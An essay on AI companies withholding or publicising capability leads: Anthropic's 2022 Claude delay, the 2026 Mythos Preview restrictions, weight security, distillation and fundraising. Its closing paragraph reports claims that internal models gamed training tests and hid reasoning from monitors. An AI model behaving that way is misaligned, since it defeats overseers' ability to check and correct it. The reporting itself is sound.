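In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot and decided not to release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had feared starting an arms race. This is the closest known case of a company withholding an AI system to avoid speeding up others.

Unlike the firms in the patent-race models, which hide a breakthrough to improve their chances of winning, Anthropic said it held the chatbot back to gain time for safety work. Doing so meant giving up a chance to lead the market.

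### What Anthropic had in 2022

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in early 2021, and it had about 50 staff when it decided to hold the model back. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy, it trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that training had just finished that summer and that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. For the rest of the year Claude was an internal model, used by Anthropic but not available to the public.

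Anthropic also generally did not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced abilities.

It is less clear how much of this Anthropic hid from rivals. Amodei said in a podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He may have meant that they had similar models, or that they knew about Claude. Either way, the people who did not know what such a chatbot could do were mainly customers, investors and the public.

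### Why it waited

*Core views*, published on 8 March 2023, covers the decision in two sentences. Anthropic chose to use Claude for safety research rather than release it, and began deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. The same passage says the company keeps most of its capabilities research to itself because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but it doesn't quite give this as the reason for holding Claude back.

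Amodei has been more explicit about the motives. In 2024 he gave Perrigo two. One was a worry about what the model might do once released, which led to more internal testing. The other was a wish to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In the 2026 interview he mentioned only the race, which he had feared would "not give us enough time to build these systems safely".

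All these accounts date from after ChatGPT's release, and no internal document from 2022 has become public. The closest substitute is an outsider's recollection of a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before the release. He left believing that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the standard.

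The timing of the release is better evidence. A company afraid of starting a race would wait until somebody else had started one. If Claude had only been unfinished, Anthropic would have released it once it worked well enough, and if safety testing had been the only obstacle, once the tests came out well. Anthropic's explanation fits the fear of starting a race, since the company cited what rivals had released and not any test result. Amodei gave similar reasoning, saying that once another company had set off the arms race, "now we can release our model".

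That timing would also suit a start-up that needed money and had just seen a competitor prove that customers wanted chatbots. Amodei thought a race was dangerous partly because it would leave less time for safety testing, so the fear of a race can't be fully separated from the concern about testing. Fear of provoking rivals was probably one reason Anthropic held Claude back, but it was not the only one.

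### ChatGPT and the response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, which made it one of the fastest product launches in history, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard |
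| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic discloses that it trained Claude in spring 2022 and has begun deploying it |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic introduces Claude to the public, and OpenAI introduces GPT-4, a more capable model |
| March 2023 | Google launches Bard |

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written three years after ChatGPT's launch, describes the launch as the accidental start of an arms race. Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and China's large technology companies rushed to build chatbots. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes more cautiously that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

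The dates show ChatGPT's effect on deployment most clearly. Google announced Bard only 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, which it could do because Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model it already had. Google and other large companies had been developing similar systems, but had moved slowly because they feared that chatbots might misbehave and cause legal and economic trouble. ChatGPT's popularity made those fears count for less. Google's researchers already knew that a chatbot was possible, but now their company was much more eager to release one. As in Moscow after Hiroshima, a public event influenced the people who controlled the money much more than private knowledge had.

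There is less evidence that ChatGPT sped up research than that it sped up product launches. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it beforehand. Microsoft's $10 billion went to OpenAI, which was already ahead, rather than to a rival trying to catch up, and the two companies had already made a $1 billion deal several years earlier. An investment that large would probably lead to more capable models later, but companies were already training larger models each year, and nobody can say precisely how much of the later growth ChatGPT caused.

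### How much time the delay gained

Amodei estimates that "the world probably gained a few months". According to Perrigo, ChatGPT was released about three months after the decision to hold Claude back, so the decision could have gained roughly three months at most, unless releasing Claude would have provoked a stronger reaction than ChatGPT did.

Holding Claude back may have gained much less time. Anthropic was little known, and Claude might have attracted researchers and a few business customers without alarming Google's management. If there was a one-in-three chance that releasing Claude would have had the effect ChatGPT had, the expected delay was about one month. Nobody can check that probability, because the only launch anyone observed was OpenAI's, and even that seems to have surprised the industry.

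The value of the delay also depends on how people used it. Anthropic used Claude for safety research, but neither *Core views* nor Amodei's later accounts identify a result that the company would have missed if it had released the model in September. The delay may even have had a drawback for safety, because if an earlier release had started the race a few months sooner, it might also have started the political debate sooner. Perrigo writes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and in July 2023 Amodei testified about them to the US Senate.

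### Leaks and general excitement

*Core views* set off an argument among readers concerned with AI safety, partly in the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum post that introduced the essay. One commenter claimed that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees in 2022. He gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence for this explanation.

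If he was right, Anthropic helped start the race it was trying to prevent, but that does not show it should have released Claude. Another commenter ranked a company's options by how much they speed up the field. Building nothing speeds it up least, followed by building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, publicising it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. On this ranking, the leak moved Anthropic from the second option to the third, which still speeds up the field less than a release. The leak is a reason not to have built Claude, or not to have shown it to people outside the company.

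A third commenter thought that training an advanced model and keeping it private would have been a good strategy without the huge excitement about AI. Information gets out, and often a competitor mainly needs to know that something is possible. But amid this excitement, competitors will try the same things anyway, so a leak may not matter much. This argument works better for 2023 than for the summer of 2022, when most people outside the field had never used a capable chatbot and Anthropic still had something to hide from them.

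The same commenter pointed out that replication is not always so easy. Rivals that hear of an advance can copy the approach if it came from simply making a model larger. If it came from a clever trick, they learn only that the trick exists, though hundreds of capable people may then start looking for it. Anthropic's founders had helped to show that larger models trained on more data reliably perform better, and this was public knowledge by 2022. Rivals that heard about Claude would therefore probably have known roughly how to match it.

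### What Anthropic gave up

According to Perrigo, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei believes the company ceded the lead in consumer AI. In 2024 he still suspected the decision had been the right choice, but added that "it's not totally clear-cut".

Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each player does better by moving ahead, whatever the other does, but when both move ahead they end up worse off than if both had held back. A company that holds back alone loses customers and doesn't stop the race. Amodei's answer was to change the incentives by competing. If a company can sell advanced models while following strict safety rules, its rivals may have to adopt similar rules. He calls this a "race to the top".

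By this reasoning, Anthropic gave up some influence in 2022, because a company with the world's most popular chatbot could have done more to shape industry practices than one that released its chatbot four months later. The loss is easy to exaggerate, however, because Anthropic later promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies even though Anthropic had never led the consumer market.

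Holding the model back may also have earned Anthropic some trust. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the release of language models as a form of costly signalling, in which an action is convincing because it requires a sacrifice. The brief treated the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to encourage. A co-author sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly unhappy about the comparison.

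But OpenAI could not have matched Anthropic's restraint in the summer of 2022 without knowing about it, and telling OpenAI would have revealed the model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision until March 2023, after Google had announced Bard. A company that hides an advance to avoid provoking its rivals therefore has difficulty using the same decision to persuade them to slow down too.

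### From holding back to "pushing the frontier"

*Core views* argued that some safety research can be done only on frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence, and that Anthropic had to balance this against the danger of speeding up the technology. It never promised that the company would stay behind its competitors. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it did not discuss how the company's actions would affect other laboratories, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate.

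A commenter in the forum discussion nevertheless reported being told by an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with the release of Claude, because a "smaller" gap implied that Claude was still ahead of anything the public could use. GPT-4 came out on the day of Claude's public launch, which probably made the objection moot.

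The issue came up again in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise. Others who had followed the company closely replied that they had never heard of such a promise, or that Anthropic had only spoken of staying on the frontier. No written promise has surfaced, so the dispute is mostly about private conversations and how people understood them.

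Amodei explains the difference by calling 2022 a "one-time overhang". A few companies had models much better than anything the public had seen, and the first release would reveal all of that progress at once. After ChatGPT, no later release could have the same effect. This is a good reason not to repeat the 2022 decision, but it covers only one of the ways a release can speed up rivals. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum essay, complains that people lump several of these together as "race dynamics". In another, which the essay describes, each better model gives other companies a reason to pursue more capable models at the expense of safety. That can happen with every release, and a company that keeps releasing the best model contributes to it more than one that stays slightly behind.

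Anthropic no longer describes itself as reluctant to move the frontier. Amodei said in February 2026 that its goal had been to stay on the frontier while working on safety and security. That June, after the company released a model that it said scored 10 to 20 points above its predecessor and other frontier models, its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that "we are pushing the frontier in a safe manner". In April Anthropic had withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could attack computer systems. But *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model on the same day, so rivals knew about the lead at once.

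## Claude Mythos Preview: the lead announced, the model withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. When the company held back its first Claude in 2022, it also kept quiet about the model, but this time it published the model's results and restricted its use. It tried to keep others from misusing or copying the model (secrecy against theft) but did almost nothing to keep rivals from learning how capable it was (secrecy against alarm).

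### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the announcement, compares the model's scores on standard tests with those of the leading OpenAI and Google models.

| Test | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 77.8% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 56.8% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
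| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% |

The lead was large in software engineering and negligible on science questions, where all three models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic also combined hundreds of tests into one index and found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as before. The estimate varies with where the earlier period ends, and the trend is based on only a few models.

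Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought this sped up its overall research by less than a factor of two, since experiments also need computing power. A rival laboratory would probably find these estimates more worrying than any test score, because they suggest that the model is helping Anthropic extend its lead.

Most of the publicity was about computer security. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its program for defenders, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

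Many of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details rather than the details themselves. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing about the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches the code. This resembles the proof without disclosure in Kocourek's patent-race model.

### What it kept back

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners at launch and also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The terms limited all of them to security work. The partners included Google, which builds competing models, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. A company trying to hide its lead from rivals would not have given these two access.

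Anthropic also withheld the method, so rivals learned that it had made advances but not what they were. It attributed the faster improvement to particular advances by its human researchers, but told the public only that the details were "research-sensitive" and shared more with outside reviewers. It even removed engineering details from its published examples of the model's mistakes.

The model's existence was a secret only briefly. Anthropic staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. According to mtslive's *The Day After Mythos*, a misconfigured publishing system exposed details of the model at the end of March. A Gizmodo writer considered whether the leak was a disguised advertisement, but became more inclined to think it genuine after Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of a product as well.

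### Why it withheld the model

Anthropic said it withheld the model because criminals and hostile governments could use it to break into computers. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Publicity was part of this plan. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* explained that disclosing the threat would make people defend themselves, while releasing the capability could cause a disaster.

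The nearest precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted on a general worry about what easily generated text might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in software that almost everyone uses.

Anthropic does not give fear of a race as a reason for withholding the model in either the introduction to the system card or the Glasswing announcement. In the announcement, it argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. In May Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI, according to *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The policy paper gives two scenarios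 for 2028, one in which the United States leads by 12 to 24 months and one in which the two countries are roughly level. Anthropic published it five weeks after announcing Mythos, which suggests that the company was not worried about alarming China.

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked the computers to serve it to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this accusation grew louder as Anthropic's services became less reliable, and that the company said its motive was purely safety. But a leaked Anthropic draft gives the suspicion some support. The Information quotes it as calling Mythos "very expensive" to serve and saying that Anthropic would have to make it much more efficient before any general release.

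Both explanations may be true. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 for restricted use and Fable 5 for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the two are identical except that Fable refuses or weakens its answers on several dangerous subjects. That fits a company that had been waiting for safeguards, but it fits one that had been waiting for computing power just as well. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* takes up the question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous.

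Preventing copying is another possible motive for withholding the model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually less capable, but costs far less than repeating the original research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Chinese commentators dismissed the complaint as hypocritical, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

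Limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 vetted organizations made distillation much harder. The Glasswing announcement doesn't mention this benefit, so there is no good evidence that it influenced the decision. By June, Anthropic clearly cared about preventing distillation, because it built Fable 5 to refuse requests that looked like distillation.

### What it takes to prevent theft

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, describes five levels of protection, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

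| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND thought the fifth level was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Google DeepMind has since used these levels to set its own security targets. Anthropic uses a separate scheme. It did not design its ASL-3 safeguards, introduced in May 2025, to stop a state specifically targeting the company, which puts them at roughly RAND's third level. It says the protections on Mythos Preview are at least as strong. So a determined foreign intelligence service might still have been able to steal the model.

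One of the 2025 safeguards limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 100 megabits a second could copy them in 22 hours. With a cap of one megabit a second, the same theft would take 93 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. This kind of limit protects the weights even if everyone knows the model exists, but it can't keep the model's existence secret, because a single sentence is enough to reveal it.

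Methods are harder to guard than weights because researchers remember them and can change employers. To protect them, a laboratory can divide its teams, limit who sees each result and stop publishing. Preventing distillation requires different precautions, since the attacker may look like an ordinary paying customer. The developer has to verify its customers, watch for suspicious patterns of questions and refuse some requests.

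Anthropic also restricted help with building rival models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at work on the most advanced language models, without the user being able to see when they operate. One stated aim was to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Here, Anthropic feared that rivals would speed up by using its product, not by reacting to its lead.

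### What it would take to avoid alarm

A developer that wants to keep its rivals calm has to hide much more, as the table shows.

| | To prevent theft | To avoid alarm | Anthropic's choice for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Guard them | Guard them, since a thief could test the model | Guarded |
| Methods | Hide how they work | Hide that there has been an advance | Admitted the advance and hid the details |
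| Test results | Can publish | Hide or understate | Published |
| Staff | Keep methods confidential | Keep the model's existence confidential | Existence leaked after about five weeks of wide internal use |
| Computing power | Secure it | Disguise what it is for | Published prices that showed the model was expensive |
| Customers | Vet and monitor them | Have none outside the company | About 50 organizations |

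Using Mythos Preview for defence would have made it almost impossible to hide the lead. Anthropic had to report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who had to issue fixes. Any competent security team that suddenly saw so many serious flaws, some of them decades old, would have realised that somebody had a powerful new tool.

Three years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the model's test scores but withheld its size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, so the secrecy was mainly meant to keep rivals from stealing OpenAI's methods.

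OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would make other developers hurry and cut corners on safety. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the launch's timing and publicity would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and announcing it more quietly would each reduce acceleration. But OpenAI noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. The system card is unusually direct evidence that an AI company considered playing down an advance to avoid provoking rivals, although OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra delay.

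Some precautions both protect a lead from theft and help hide it. If fewer people know about a project, fewer can steal from it or talk about it, and a model without outside users can't be distilled or publicly tested. But visible precautions against theft can also alarm rivals, because they suggest that there is something valuable to protect.

Officials in Beijing asked why Anthropic was denying China access to Mythos for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Chinese alarm grew in June, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, took the controls as proof that Washington wanted "an absolute monopoly", according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm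 builds AI tools to rival Mythos*.

The restrictions also gave other countries a reason to build alternatives. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a system that switches between publicly available models, saying it offered frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Sakana was responding more to the loss of access than to the size of Anthropic's lead. Axios adds that American laboratories may now hesitate to show their best models because they fear their own government, which would be a new reason for concealment, unrelated to rivals.

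### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had a competing product within weeks. By late June, 11 weeks after the Mythos announcement, it had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

OpenAI must have done most of the underlying work earlier, as it had with GPT-4 before ChatGPT's success. The announcement may have affected when OpenAI released the security model and how widely, but we can't tell from the dates alone. OpenAI was also close enough behind that hiding Mythos would have gained Anthropic little time. Other companies were close on particular tasks too. Aisle, a security firm, claimed in June that its system already outperformed Mythos in several tests.

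### China's response

The most direct Chinese response came on 24 June, when Zhou presented a tool for finding software flaws that he called "China's version of Mythos". *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports his argument that China faced "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with such models while China had nothing similar. He compared the situation to nuclear deterrence and said China needed an equivalent weapon.

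This language describes an effort to catch up, with Mythos as the stated cause. The product is less convincing. 360 said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify these claims. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind in basic ability, and said 360 compensated by combining them with security expertise and automated tools. Much of this probably existed before April. Zhou also sells security products and sits on China's top political advisory body, so, like Ovchinnikov in the Soviet Union, he had something to gain by presenting a foreign lead as a military threat.

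*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how security firms and elite universities also reorganized their work on attack and defence to counter the new threat. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a roughly similar estimate in June, putting the American lead at six to nine months.

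There were also signs of discouragement. ChinaTalk summarises an article in Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, that was pessimistic about the business prospects of laboratories that give away less capable models. But Chinese companies kept releasing models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Both must have been in development before Anthropic's announcement, so they are also poor evidence that it prompted Chinese companies to try to catch up.

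The Chinese government reacted cautiously in public. Officials worried that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon, but people familiar with their thinking told The Business Times that Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic. It was preparing possible sanctions in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies first. Washington had threatened to do so over alleged copying, and Anthropic had added to the dispute by accusing Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's answers, The Next Web reports.

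The clearest policy change under discussion in China was a defensive one, a national-security law against AI theft. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July while considering the law. The same month, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI risks. News of a dangerous capability can therefore make a rival government more careful as well as more competitive.

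### How much of the spending Mythos explains

China was spending more on AI in 2026, but the increase began too early for Mythos to have caused it. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes 18 months of heavy state funding up to August 2026, including new national funds and commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan. This funding therefore began in early 2025, about 14 months before the announcement. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) had already described an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national computing network and subsidies at every stage from chips to applications.

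Later announcements have other explanations. At the end of April 2026, a senior Chinese official said the country must be able to withstand "any containment or suppression". Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) links the statement to Beijing's decision to block the sale of Manus to Meta. In July, Iris Deng's *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI 'token factories'* (2026) reported a plan to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in Beijing in the second half of the year. The stated purpose was to support the sale of AI output, which companies measure in units of text called tokens.

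None of these reports describes a budget decision that cited Mythos, which would be much stronger evidence. The announcement probably explains most of Zhou's rhetoric and the timing of his launch, and it helped put computer security on the agenda between Washington and Beijing. It probably had little effect on Chinese investment in AI in 2026. China already wanted to lead in AI by 2030, and the shortage of advanced chips limited how much faster its developers could go, regardless of what they knew about Anthropic. In the worked example at the start, a leader gains nothing by hiding its lead from a rival that is already working as fast as it can.

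That chip limit may be looser than it looks. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (early December 2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, however, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. The Commerce Department had just issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, another measure to stop foreigners from using it without permission.

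On 6 October, Anthropic widened access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, by opening three levels of access for security professionals who could show they qualified. It moved the Glasswing partners into one of these levels. Tang's deadline for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos was then less than three months away.

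## Raising money while keeping secrets: OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic told almost nobody about the Claude model it held back in 2022, but it publicised Mythos Preview. AI companies more often choose publicity because they depend on outsiders for money, staff, sales and political support, and a company that understates its progress gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

### Who has to be persuaded

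In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that the organization should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". He worried that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might use shared science to build a dangerous system, but he did not mention that good results might make rivals hurry. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

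Investors pay for what they think a company will be able to do. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", meaning AI that can do most human work. On 31 March OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment that valued it at $300 billion. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion on 3 March, and three days later told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Both companies may have believed their forecasts, but a company trying to avoid provoking its rivals would not have published them.

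By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion and had passed OpenAI's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, was still restricted. Rapidly growing sales explain much of the rise, but the company could evidently raise money on a model that few people could use, as long as investors knew about it.

A company that deliberately made its models look weaker would risk slower growth, because customers notice quickly when a company seems to be falling behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 150% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, although demand may also dip in summer.

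When talking to governments, companies have often exaggerated a rival's progress instead of playing down their own. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Chinese officials and researchers hear such arguments too. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

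A company can't easily confine its message to one audience. It could brief investors privately, but some investors are rivals. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, Google and Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, were among the companies that bought a further $26 billion of stock privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

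### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said their first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In September 2024, Reuters reported that the company had ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion, still without a product.

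Gross told Reuters that he wanted investors who would accept a couple of years of research before anything reached the market. Sutskever said Safe Superintelligence would scale up its models differently from OpenAI, but did not explain how. Investors may have heard more in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the company discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container.

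These precautions protected Safe Superintelligence's methods and people, but the company never hid its aim, which was as ambitious as any in the industry. Its founders said it had no product because they wanted to insulate the research from commercial pressure. None of their public statements suggests that they wanted to avoid provoking OpenAI or Google. The company is therefore good evidence that a secretive laboratory can raise money, but a poor example of secrecy meant to avoid alarming rivals.

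The investors were relying mainly on Sutskever's reputation. He had helped create the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 and had then led research at OpenAI, a record few founders have. The $3 billion that the company had raised by April 2025 is also relatively small, less than 3% of what Anthropic raised in November 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research spending was smaller than it looked, because his competitors spent much of their money on serving customers.

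Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, according to CNBC, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. A famous founder who says nothing about his results may attract as much attention as one who publishes them. Outsiders also can't distinguish a company that is hiding a lead from one that has none, so it is hard to know whether the silence concealed anything that would have alarmed a competitor.

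In the same interview, Sutskever said he might release something earlier than planned. He thought people would not understand powerful AI until they saw it, and that seeing it would make companies more cautious and governments more active. If he is right, a visible lead could provoke more safety work as well as more competition.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that other researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, were close to solving it. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model working on the task with little supervision. Buckmaster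 said OpenAI's solution followed the approach he and Alpöge had been taking. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had entered into its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

By OpenAI's own account, news of a rival's progress was enough to prompt this attempt to catch up. The prize was unusual for the AI industry because almost all the credit for a proof goes to whoever finishes first, as in the simplest patent races.

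The next month OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the manuscripts also included progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

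Anthropic had been open about its own work on that problem. In August it announced that an unreleased Claude had produced a partial result, but said it did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. Rivals might have found that reassuring, but the forecast was probably honest, since the timeline Alpöge later published for the successful argument starts on 6 October.

On 20 November Alpöge released what he said was a full proof, found with Claude. His announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted, but later reports described it as an internal model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians who use Lean took about a day to check it. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they describe four tests:

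- The code has to state the hypothesis correctly. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
- The code has to compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two and found that they matched.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, some written by outsiders in other languages, accepted it.

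The mathematicians declared full confidence in the proof of the original hypothesis, but their statement does not cover the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the argument.

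A checked proof is much better evidence of a model's ability than a company's description of it. Outsiders could confirm the result without using the model or learning how Anthropic had trained it. But the proof doesn't show how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge chose the direction, and by his account Claude then supplied the decisive step and outpaced him near the end. Rivals also can't see how many attempts failed or how much computing power the work took.

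### Warning or advertisement

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. The models were learning to game the tests used in training, and some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

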